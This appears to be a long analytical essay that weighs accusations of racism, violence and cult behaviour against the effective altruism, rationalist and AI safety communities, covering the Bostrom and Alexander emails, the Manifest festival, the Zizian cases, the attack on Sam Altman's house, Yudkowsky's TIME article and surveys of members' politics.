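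Neoreactionaries put LessWrong on a map of their websites. This puzzled LessWrong's users, because few of them had called themselves neoreactionaries in the site's survey. One user suggested an explanation using a hypothetical society of 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, where five of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read LessWrong. The neoreactionaries would think of it as one of their sites because half of them read it, but they would make up only about 1% of its readers.

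The example explains how both impressions could be accurate, but not why neoreactionaries would be ten times as likely as liberals to read LessWrong, as it assumes. Other users suggested that neoreactionaries liked the site's libertarian streak, its distrust of academic consensus, or its habit of following arguments even to odd conclusions. Early LessWrong probably did appeal unusually strongly to neoreactionaries, even if hardly any of its readers were neoreactionaries.

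### The email attributed to Scott Alexander

Alexander is a psychiatrist, and for most of his career he has written about AI risk without working on it. He became more involved in the field in 2025 by co-writing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

In June 2020 Alexander took his blog offline because a New York Times reporter, Cade Metz, planned to print his full name. Metz's article, published in February 2021, presented the blog as a guide to how Silicon Valley thinks and said that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the writer on race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, the subject of the post, and not about race.

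Within days Topher Brennan, who had known Alexander online, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. The email called HBD "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". It said that neoreactionaries produced a great deal of garbage with a few nuggets of gold in it, and it asked Brennan never to tell anyone what it said.

Thorstad reproduced the email in October 2024 and warned that he could not confirm it was genuine. He had asked publicly for credible denials and found none, and Alexander had declined his invitation to comment. Alexander's silence is weak evidence that the email is genuine, because some people refuse on principle to discuss private correspondence, but someone who had not written it would have had an obvious reason to say so.

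Alexander's published writing makes the question less important than it looks. Gaensbauer (2024) shared Thorstad's post on the EA Forum as *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*. David Mathers, a longtime reader of the blog, pointed out there that Alexander had used similar language in public. According to Mathers, Alexander put a "moderate probability" on some HBD views in his review of a book by the political writer Richard Hanania. In January 2025 Alexander defended the psychologist Richard Lynn's estimates of average IQ by country, which are extremely low for much of Africa. He argued that anyone who blames environment for low scores should expect the lowest scores where poverty and malnutrition are worst. His argument was about environment, but one of his readers then calculated that genes might explain two-thirds of the African gap if Lynn was right. Alexander returned to the subject in a follow-up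 post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast carried that February as *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ* (2025).

If the email is genuine, it mostly adds information about Alexander's strategy, since it would mean that he had at one time been more sympathetic in private than he wanted people to know. Another longtime reader objected that Alexander had pushed back against discussions of HBD on his blog. Mathers answered that Alexander's reason matters, because a blogger may discourage a topic either to protect his reputation or to oppose a harmful idea. He guessed that Alexander's motives were a bit of both.

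Mathers also defended the Times. He thought the article left readers believing that Alexander was sceptical of feminism and social justice, that white nationalists were among his followers, and that he had some sympathy for hereditarian views about race. He thought all of this was true. Even if the article's overall impression was roughly correct, Alexander could still be right that the sentence about Murray was unfair, since a reader would naturally take it to be about race.

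### Nick Bostrom's email

Of the people involved in these cases, Bostrom is the most central to AI safety. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than almost any other to bring the subject to a wide audience, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where many researchers in the field began their careers.

In 1996, when he was a graduate student, Nick Bostrom sent an email about blunt speech to a mailing list of Extropians. He gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant average IQ and did not dislike Black people. He then used a racial slur to illustrate what he thought most people would hear in the sentence.

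In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, so he published the email himself with an apology. He called it "disgusting", said that it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised to the list within a day of sending it. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his area of expertise and that he would leave the question to others. Many readers had wanted a plain "no" to that question and thought his answer undermined the apology.

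The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's conferences and its online forum, responded within days. Its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* (2023) condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and affirmed a "core belief that all people count equally". Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected in the top-voted reply. He thought it unclear whether the statement condemned the email or the apology, which he and many others found reasonable. He also denied that equality was a core belief. He argued that effective altruists value people about equally because human beings seem to differ very little in their capacity for experience, and that they would face a real dilemma if that turned out to be false. He expected any variation to be small and not to match racist stereotypes.

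Other users thought that Habryka had misread a standard statement of impartiality, which means only that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it had meant exactly that. Its representative confirmed that the statement was aimed at the 1996 email. He apologised for the wording, which staff had first drafted as a quotation for journalists, but stood by the decision to make a statement.

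Habryka's position alarmed people because it seems to make equality depend on future research. But the view he described values people's wellbeing according to how much they can suffer or enjoy life, which IQ doesn't measure. A person who scores 85 on an IQ test feels a broken leg as much as one who scores 115, so even somebody who fully accepted HBD would have no reason under this view to care less about Black people's wellbeing.

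Some defenders pointed out that effective altruists had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on malaria nets and other aid, mostly for Africa. A reader from outside the movement replied that people can believe Africans are less intelligent and still send them aid. She was right that generosity doesn't rule out condescension, but it is hard to reconcile with hatred.

In March 2023 a post on the EA Forum called for Bostrom to resign as director. The university investigated him and, according to Bostrom's website, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The institute closed in April 2024 after years of administrative conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Outside the movement, Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) blamed effective altruism as a whole for "reactionary, often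 racist intellectual defenses of inequality". One man's 1996 email, written well before the movement existed, is not enough evidence for that conclusion about the whole movement.

### Manifest

Manifest is a yearly festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The company Manifold Markets and a related nonprofit, Manifund, hold it at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that Lightcone owns. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that Manifest had hosted several people with links to eugenics or scientific racism.

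Critics named the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, whose paper *Defending Eugenics* favours a non-coercive kind. They also named the geneticist and writer Razib Khan, whom the New York Times had dropped as a contributor after Gawker reported that he had written for the anti-immigration site VDARE. Another was the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had resigned from a senior post at Michigan State University after students and staff accused him of promoting scientific racism, which he denies. Hanania was also a guest. In August 2023 he had acknowledged that he used to write for far-right sites under a pseudonym, and said that he had abandoned those views. Critics also quoted his post from May 2023, which said that the United States needed more "policing, incarceration and surveillance of black people".

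*Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest* accused the Guardian article of bizarre factual errors, at least one of which the newspaper corrected. The article also repeated a claim by the bankruptcy estate of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's company, that FTX money had helped to buy Lighthaven. Habryka denied this. An attendee writing in Quillette (2024) called the reporting shabby and remembered a lecture on derivatives, a debate about AI and a night market. But the article's errors did not affect the guest list, which the organisers had published themselves.

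*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), a pseudonymous post, supports the main complaint, although its writer enjoyed the festival and expected to go again. The writer counted eight special guests at Manifest and a sister event, LessOnline, who belonged under the label of eugenics or HBD. Those eight would be at most 14% of the 57 speakers on Manifest's website. The post also describes a party that Yarvin gave at his house for people from the festival, which attracted most of those interested in race along with others who were merely curious. A member of the Lighthaven team replied that the post used "racist" without defining it, so readers could not tell whether the word was a grave accusation or a description of somebody's empirical beliefs, but conceded that Manifest was by far the most eager of the venue's clients to invite "edgy" speakers.

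Austin Chen, who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, responded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He had looked for notable, interesting people who would enjoy the event. He invited Hanania because of his support for prediction markets, and Anomaly because of a talk on screening embryos. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful and did not endorse everything his guests believed, but he defended every invitation. He estimated that 15 to 25% of attendees identified as effective altruists, and said that no effective altruist funder had sponsored the festival.

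Chen also said the organisers had worried months beforehand that inviting too many controversial people would keep reasonable people away, and had tried to balance the list with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". At least one person did stay away, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank. He wrote under Chen's post that he would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest, but did not want to spend a weekend balancing out people like Hanania. A Black attendee had nearly stayed at home for the same reason. This person walked past somebody asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains", but found many of the edgier guests kind and did not regret going.

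The organisers kept inviting such guests after the criticism, as a list by Thorstad shows.

| Year | Disputed guests, according to Thorstad |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anomaly spoke; Hanania's talk became a book signing after protests |
| 2024 | Anomaly, Khan, Hsu and Brian Chau spoke; Hanania was a special guest |
| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux spoke |
| 2026 | Khan, Hsu and Cremieux spoke |

Cremieux is the pen name of a blogger who writes about genetics and IQ. The chapter titles of the recording *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026* suggest that the session was mostly about ancient DNA, embryo screening and university tenure, with "controversies" at the end.

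Several well-known people in AI safety spoke at Manifest in 2024, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The disputed guests were not AI safety researchers. One of them, Chau, ran a group that campaigns against restrictions on AI, and Chen invited him to debate Holly Elmore, who wants to pause AI development. The accusation against AI safety researchers is therefore that they share a venue and a social circle with people like the disputed guests and don't mind enough.

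### Thorstad's series on human biodiversity

Thorstad used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruists supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's donors, has paid for some of his research on AI. He began his series in 2024 with an introduction, followed by one part each on Manifest, Hanania and Alexander.

He works mostly from what people have published, which he quotes at length, and leaves out documents whose authenticity he has significant reason to doubt. In the part on Alexander, he reproduced the disputed email and drew six conclusions from it, citing other evidence for each. He invited people to comment before he published. Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent four paragraphs of context for one of her remarks, and he printed them.

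He mainly concludes that prominent rationalists have given HBD undeserved attention and respectability, and that debating it is itself harmful. He also finds that HBD plays a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists. Many critics treat the two as one movement and omit this difference.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. He listed Charles Murray as Alexander's choice for "welfare czar", but the choice came from a blog post in which Alexander imagined waking up as Donald Trump, gave the Treasury to the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin and made Bernie Sanders vice president. In the discussion that Gaensbauer started, Mathers came to think that the list was mostly a joke, though one that still reflected Alexander's leanings. Alexander had also supported Project Prevention, a charity that pays drug addicts to be sterilised or use long-term contraception.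 Another user, Nick Laing, objected to Thorstad's description of the charity, pointing out that about 61% of its clients were white and that its founder had spent much of her life looking after children nobody else wanted. Mathers agreed that her motives seemed kind, since she had adopted addicts' children, but thought Thorstad was worried about Alexander's reasons for supporting her.

Another complaint was that Thorstad never argues that HBD is false. He doesn't strictly need to, because he is asking how much influence it has and what harm it does, but leaving this out limits whom he can persuade. One EA Forum user said that a different critic's list of poor arguments against HBD had pushed him towards believing it.

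### What the cases can and cannot show

The emails are evidence about two influential men. Bostrom wrote his at 23, and in his apology at 49 he would not rule out a genetic explanation. Alexander's public writing alone shows that he takes some hereditarian claims seriously. Neither man has called for anyone to lose any rights, so on this evidence neither meets the definitions of extremism given earlier.

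Manifest is better evidence about institutions. Chen knew about the objections to Hanania by 2023 and invited him again, so the later invitation can't be explained by ignorance of his history. Repeated invitations over four years show that the organisers think such guests contribute enough to outweigh the offence they cause. But only Manifest's organisers made that decision. Lightcone rented them the building and has said it doesn't endorse everyone who uses it.

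None of this can show how common racist views are, because critics were looking for the worst examples. Suppose that 1% of educated people have at some time written something as bad as Bostrom's email, and that critics search the archives of 100 prominent people. The chance that they find at least one such document is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

These communities have also been arguing in public since the 1990s, so there is an unusually large public record to search. But people hide views that could get them fired, and a search of archives will miss anyone who was careful. A 2020 survey of Alexander's readers included a direct question about HBD, and is a much better guide to how many of them believe in it.

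How one judges these cases also depends on what one thinks of open debate. Defenders see willingness to listen to offensive people as a virtue. Chen argued that a prediction market only works if people who disagree are willing to bet against each other, and that meeting opponents in person reminds us that they are human. Another attendee credited Hanania with telling his right-leaning readers things they did not want to hear. In the EA Forum thread *Do better please*, a commenter argued that research on intelligence matters to effective altruism because lead, parasites and iodine deficiency lower children's IQ. That is a good reason to study IQ, but studying those effects doesn't require comparing races.

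Critics see the same openness as a way in for racists, and a racist commenter on Slate Star Codex once explained how to use it to recruit people like the blog's readers to the white nationalist cause. A former member of the community reposted the passage in the thread Gaensbauer began. The commenter called arguments about IQ "entry points to non-universalist thought". He wrote that a newcomer would reject an appeal to white identity, but might accept a claim about average intelligence as an ordinary question of fact. Once the newcomer had given up on equality in one respect, he would find it easier to give it up in others. In 2023 and 2024 an EA Forum user posting as Ives Parr argued at length for genetic differences in IQ between nations, and defended citing Mankind Quarterly, a journal long associated with race science. These examples show that some people have tried to use the communities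 this way, but not how many readers they converted.

A group can change because people leave, even if nobody in it is converted. Suppose that 60 of 600 people at a conference are there partly for HBD. If a third of the other 540 stop coming, the 60 will go from 10% of the attendees to 14%, which may lead a few more of the others to stay away. The organisers of Manifest had this danger in mind when they looked for kinder guests.

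Chau had to defend his views on AI on stage against an opponent who knew the subject, but Manifest's organisers told the Guardian that they had not asked anyone to talk about race and IQ, so people discussed it in corridors and at parties. According to the pseudonymous attendee, they first tested a stranger's sympathies by mentioning an interest in "demographics". Someone who hears about HBD only from people who first checked that he was receptive is unlikely to hear the best arguments against it.

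## Cases behind the accusations of violence and cult behaviour

The accusation of violence draws mainly on two cases. The Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community in California, have been linked to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. In April 2026, a man who feared that AI would wipe out humanity allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Several writers claim more broadly that effective altruism or AI safety as a whole is a cult.

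### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as their leader. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, calls them a "loosely connected small group". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). The group's members were mostly young computer scientists with radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender and AI. They also thought that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting interests.

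LaSota had attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques and worked closely with Yudkowsky's institute. She later fell out with both organisations. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing masks and robes, blocked the way into a retreat the center was holding north of San Francisco, and police arrested all four. The authorities allege that she then faked her death to escape the charges. In February 2023, almost two years before the last killings, members of the community posted a public warning about her on LessWrong.

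By February 2026, seven Zizians were in jail awaiting trial in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Five of them are accused of killing or attacking someone.

| Place and date | What happened | Accused | State of the case in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2022 | Attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind, in which group member Emma Borhanian died | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Several postponements; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
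| Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Fatal shooting of Richard and Rita Zajko at home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder charges in June 2026; she denies any part in it |
| California, January 2025 | Killing of Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial |
| Vermont, January 2025 | Shootout that killed border agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut | Plea of not guilty; prosecutors want the death penalty |

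LaSota is not charged with killing anyone. She, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, face trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, where police found them living in box trucks in February 2025. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Fenton (2026) reported in November that she would act as her own lawyer in that case, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

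The cases are connected. Prosecutors accuse Zajko of supplying the gun that killed Maland, and GBH (2025) reported that the man charged with killing Lind had applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut. The Pennsylvania prosecutor is sure that Zajko did not act alone, but said in June that he did not know who had helped her. Blank's lawyer argued that he "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested".

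Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, wrote of at least six murders, which overstates what the group is accused of. Two of the six dead were members of the group: Borhanian, whom Lind shot in self-defence, according to the authorities, and Bauckholt, whom a border agent shot. The other four victims were not members.

None of the four worked on AI. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants over rent, the Zajkos were estranged from their daughter, and Maland was taking part in a traffic stop. The group did take some of its ideas from rationalists. LaSota's blog adapted rationalist writing on decision theory into a rule of never giving in to threats, and somebody who took that rule literally might escalate a quarrel with a landlord. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that the rationalist scene can produce a violent splinter group, but it gives little reason to think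 that worrying about AI makes people violent.

### Attacks linked to fear of AI

The attack on Altman's house is much better evidence of a link with fear of AI. Early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to a gate, then went on foot to OpenAI's headquarters. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, citing the federal complaint, says he told security staff he intended to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Investigators also found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

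Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, among other crimes, and his parents said he had recently had a mental health crisis. Fear of AI could still have been a motive, since a person in a crisis can act on a belief he also held when well. Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun at the same house, but Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities attributed only the earlier attack to hatred of AI.

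Moreno-Gama had a slight connection to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI said that he had no role in the organisation but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as "ambiguous" and warned him.

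PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after the attack. The Decoder (2026) reported that a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. The group said that it used only peaceful methods, such as petitions and public education, and that more people with legitimate fears might act alone if they had no peaceful outlet. PauseAI has an interest in making this argument, and this case doesn't support it very well, because Moreno-Gama had a peaceful outlet and allegedly attacked anyway.

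An earlier scare involved Stop AI, a more confrontational group whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the group. Stop AI said that it had expelled a member who renounced nonviolence, and that it had told the police it feared for the safety of people at AI companies. If that account is right, Stop AI was among the first to try to protect the companies' staff.

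The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack on Altman. The co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, condemned the violence. Moreno-Gama's writing makes it quite plausible that warnings of extinction contributed to his state of mind. But any sufficiently alarming warning, even a true one, will reach some unstable people. It seems fairer to judge the people giving the warning by whether they also say clearly that violence is wrong, and whether they act when somebody near them seems dangerous. PauseAI and Stop AI both said that violence is wrong, and Stop AI says it also acted when somebody near it seemed dangerous.

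Violence against technologists is much older than the present fear of AI. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, several of them sent to scientists. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes two longstanding kinds of anti-technology violence: attacks on infrastructure and companies, and attacks on people who represent technology. Executives, academics and researchers have all been targets. AI safety researchers might one day be targets too, since many work at AI companies.

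Scholars of terrorism think the danger is growing. In *War Against Technology*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Lubrano (2026) argues that anti-technology extremism is becoming an established cause of terrorism and political violence in Europe and North America. His timeline of recent incidents starts in November 2025 with an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that AI may be the latest and "perhaps the most totalizing" in a series of technologies to provoke violent resistance.

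These researchers group attacks largely by target, which is useful for deciding which buildings to guard but less useful for learning who influenced the attackers. An anarchist who burns a building because he sees technology as a means of domination may have read nothing about misaligned superintelligence. He would probably dislike most AI safety researchers, many of whom hope that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer.

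### Why a few offenders don't give a rate

A critic might still argue that five people accused of serious violence is far too many for such a small community. That depends on the community's size, which nobody knows. The United States has roughly five homicides a year per 100,000 people, or about 20 per 100,000 over the four years from 2022 to 2025. The table compares that rate with the five Zizians for three possible community sizes. The largest and smallest sizes are guesses, and the middle one is the older estimate of the number of active effective altruists.

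| Who counts as a member | Total | Accused per 100,000 | Compared with about 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close participants in the Bay Area scene | 1,000 | 500 | 25 times as many |
| Active effective altruists | 7,400 | 68 | 3.4 times as many |
| Regular readers of rationalist blogs | 100,000 | 5 | One quarter as many |

The comparison is crude because it matches people accused against people killed. Even so, critics and defenders who agree on the crimes can make rationalists look anywhere from 25 times as violent as other Americans to unusually peaceful, depending on which total they use. The smallest total is hard to defend because it leaves out other people with loose or former ties, even though the Zizians had themselves broken with the main rationalist organisations by 2019. That doesn't establish which of the larger totals is right.

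Even with a perfect count of the community, its rate of violence would be hard to estimate. The five accused knew one another or had friends in common, so they are closer to one event than to five independent ones. If violent groups like this form at random, at some average rate, then seeing exactly one in four years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number in that period. The top of that range is about 220 times the bottom. Adding Moreno-Gama would not help much, since he is one more person with a different motive and an even looser connection.

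### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Critics of the rhetoric often cite an article that Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023, days after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and tracking of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country that had not joined the ban was building a large cluster of chips, other states should be willing to bomb the cluster.

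He also accepted that this might lead to war. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his article as saying that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, says the article advocates risking nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere on Earth. The passage does accept a risk of nuclear war, but to stop large training runs rather than all AI research.

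Many readers took the article as a call to violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes by governments, under a policy announced in advance so that nobody would start a war by mistake. He pointed out that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and said he had chosen to state this openly where other writers would use a euphemism. He rejected violence by individuals, which he said would not stop AI anyway. An attack with a Molotov cocktail leaves the companies and their rivals in place, whereas a government can shut down every project by enforcing a ban.

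The country in Yudkowsky's example had not joined the treaty, which weakens the comparison with enforcing one. A state can't break an agreement it never signed, and bombing it would ordinarily be an act of war. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a partial precedent. Israel believed the reactor would help Iraq build a bomb, but the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Other governments may well regard the kind of strike Yudkowsky proposed as illegal aggression too.

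Whether the policy is sensible depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill five billion people, and bombing a data centre would raise the chance of one by one percentage point. The expected cost is

0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million lives.

If only the eight billion people now alive count, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least

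50 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.6 percentage points

to be worth the risk. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he would expect a well-chosen strike to achieve much more than that. Someone who puts the entire risk from AI at 1% would find the same strike reckless. His proposal is therefore only as good as his forecast, and a mistaken forecast could contribute to a nuclear war.

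None of this makes the article a call for individual attacks, which would work against the orderly international ban it proposes. The public reporting on Moreno-Gama does not establish that he read it as one.

### The cult accusation

The accusation that the community is a cult became more prominent after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post received more than a hundred million views within a day. In response, the software engineer Ian Duncan argued in his essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that the public can't judge the warning without knowing about the subculture that many of the people giving it come from.

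Duncan reports that nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall in December 2025 for the Secular Solstice, a ceremony with songs and readings about humanity's past and future. A choir of 28 sang, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who invented the ceremony and helps run LessWrong, told the audience that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold has described his role as that of a "village priest".

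This is plainly something like a religion, and Arnold doesn't hide it. But most religions aren't cults in the sense that worries people, and a yearly ceremony gives its organisers little power over anyone. Duncan's description of daily life is more troubling. He says the people involved are a "social scene" rather than a secret society, and that their friendships, funding and sexual relationships overlap and run through the institutions that want the public's trust. Such a scene can do harm without anyone planning it. If a junior researcher's landlord is dating the person who decides on her grant, she may avoid criticising either of them.

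Torres uses the word "cult" without Duncan's qualification, and argued the case at length in a December 2025 essay, *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*. The September 2026 essay compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. Its examples include Bankman-Fried, who went into finance on MacAskill's advice to give his earnings away and is now serving 25 years in prison. Another is an $18.5 million manor in Oxfordshire that Effective Ventures, the charity then responsible for the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought with little publicity as a conference venue.

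Bankman-Fried's conviction and the purchase of the manor are matters of record, and they are reasonable grounds for asking whether the movement manages money well and is honest about its spending. Extravagance is a different fault from control over followers, though, and many banks and universities also have expensive buildings. The movement made a serious error of judgement in endorsing Bankman-Fried, but customers and investors who had never heard of effective altruism also misjudged him.

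Gyges goes furthest, claiming that AI safety has a sex cult at its centre and that everyone else in the field serves "in effect" as a smokescreen for it. The essay shows that Yudkowsky has had great influence. He introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who helped to fund the company, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But this influence has not given Yudkowsky much control, since OpenAI builds the systems that he wants to ban.

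The smokescreen claim is also hard to test, because any ordinary researcher offered as a counterexample can be dismissed as part of the disguise, but "mostly", taken literally, can be checked against a headcount. McAleese's estimates add up to about 1,100 full-time staff in technical work and policy, so more than 550 of them would have to belong to a single sex cult in Berkeley. Gyges relies partly on a post by an OpenAI employee as evidence that the cult exists, but the post shows only that the rumour is well known in the industry, not that it is true.

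### What reporters have established, and what scholars mean by a cult

Journalists have made a more careful case about sexual misconduct. In February 2023 TIME published accounts from seven women connected to effective altruism. They described harassment, coercion or assault by men in the movement, and said that its mixture of work and private life had made these harder to report. A trustee of Effective Ventures acknowledged that one of the accounts was about him and apologised, then resigned soon after the article appeared. In March Bloomberg reported similar complaints from women in the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles.

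These reports establish that some women suffered misconduct and that the movement's institutions handled at least some complaints badly. Like the emails about race, they can't show how common the problem is. The phrase "sex cult" implies that the misconduct was organised or that a leader directed it, and the reports don't show either. Some critics treat polyamory, the practice of having several partners with everyone's consent, as evidence in itself. Open relationships between consenting adults can complicate a workplace, but they are not in themselves abusive.

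There is also good evidence of abusive small groups. Former members of Leverage Research, an organisation with early ties to both effective altruism and rationalism, say that long sessions in which colleagues examined one another's minds did them lasting harm. In a 2025 essay for Asterisk, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan looked into why such groups form and counted about half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though several of the groups were harmless. The damaging ones tended to isolate their members and spend enormous amounts of time on one another's psychology. Read, who is not a rationalist, had asked the same question that January and called rationalism a breeding ground for "cult-like objects".

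The community's ideals may partly explain these cases. A newcomer learns that most people reason badly, that experts are often wrong and that a few clear thinkers might save the world. These ideas can lead someone to do useful work on a neglected problem, but they can also lead them to dismiss outsiders' alarm as bad reasoning when they most need to hear it.

Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" because using it condemns a group before anyone has studied it. Those who use it, or prefer terms like "high-control group", look more at how the group treats its members than at how odd its beliefs are. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who had spent years in a political cult, identified four features that work together: a leader with charismatic authority, a belief system that promises salvation and demands personal transformation, formal systems of control such as rules and punishments, and informal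 pressure from other members.

The belief that AI will bring either paradise or extinction has some of the qualities that Lalich describes, though this doesn't apply to an effective altruist who gives only to malaria charities. Some readers find Yudkowsky charismatic, but members contradict their leaders freely and in public. The top-voted reply to the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement on Bostrom attacked the statement, and another post on the same forum called for Bostrom to resign. Many safety researchers work at companies that Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down. Most close communities put informal pressure on their members, and that pressure is probably stronger among people who think the world is at stake.

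The comparison with a cult mostly fails on formal control. No authority tells effective altruists or AI safety researchers in general whom to marry, what to read or when they may see their parents, and leaving carries no general punishment. Some of the small groups came much closer to Lalich's description. Their members lived or worked together, gave others great power over their thoughts and feelings, and had few outside friends left who might have told them to leave.

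Leaving is also much harder for some members of the larger community than for others. A software engineer in Leeds who reads Astral Codex Ten can stop reading it. A researcher in Berkeley who works for a safety nonprofit, rents a room in a house full of colleagues and met her partner at a rationalist party would find leaving much harder, even if they all wished her well.

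## What surveys show about political views

Surveys of effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalists cover thousands of people, while leaked emails and criminal charges concern a few at a time. In all three groups, most respondents lean left and few call themselves conservative. Different people ran these surveys and offered different answer choices, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

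### Effective altruists

Rethink Priorities has asked about politics in nearly every survey of the movement since 2014. In its survey of 2,078 people at the end of 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. Another 7.3% chose "libertarian", a separate option, and about 6% chose something else.

Less engaged members were probably less likely to take part, but their politics would have to be very different to overturn the result. Suppose that the movement has 7,400 active members, as 80,000 Hours once estimated, and that a fifth of them, or 1,480 people, are on the right. At most 94 of those people took the survey, so the other 1,386 would have to be among the 5,322 members who didn't. That would make 26% of nonrespondents right-leaning, nearly six times the share among respondents. Less involved members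 may well be somewhat more conservative, but a gap that large would be surprising.

Over the past decade the centre-left has grown fairly steadily, while the libertarian share is smaller than in the early surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 the combined share of left and centre-left respondents fell from about 77% to 70%, and the right-leaning share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. Some of this may be noise, since the left's share in 2022 was above its earlier trend. About 40% fewer people took the survey in 2024, so the number of right-leaning respondents hardly changed, from 79 in 2022 to at most 94 in 2024.

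One reader suggested that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals. Rethink Priorities investigated by tracing people who had logged in or given the same email address in both years.

| View in 2022 | People | Not found in 2024 | Kept the same view, among those who answered again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1,013 | 77% | 68% |
| Centre-left | 1,083 | 73% | 84% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% | 85% |
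| Centre-right | 61 | 85% | Most (very few people) |
| Right | 18 | 83% | Most (very few people) |

Of the 228 left-wing respondents who answered again, 61 now called themselves centre-left, while only seven of 292 centre-left respondents had switched to "left". The groups were of similar size, so if people had been switching at random between the two labels, about as many would have moved each way. Respondents therefore probably did drift towards the centre, at least in how they describe themselves.

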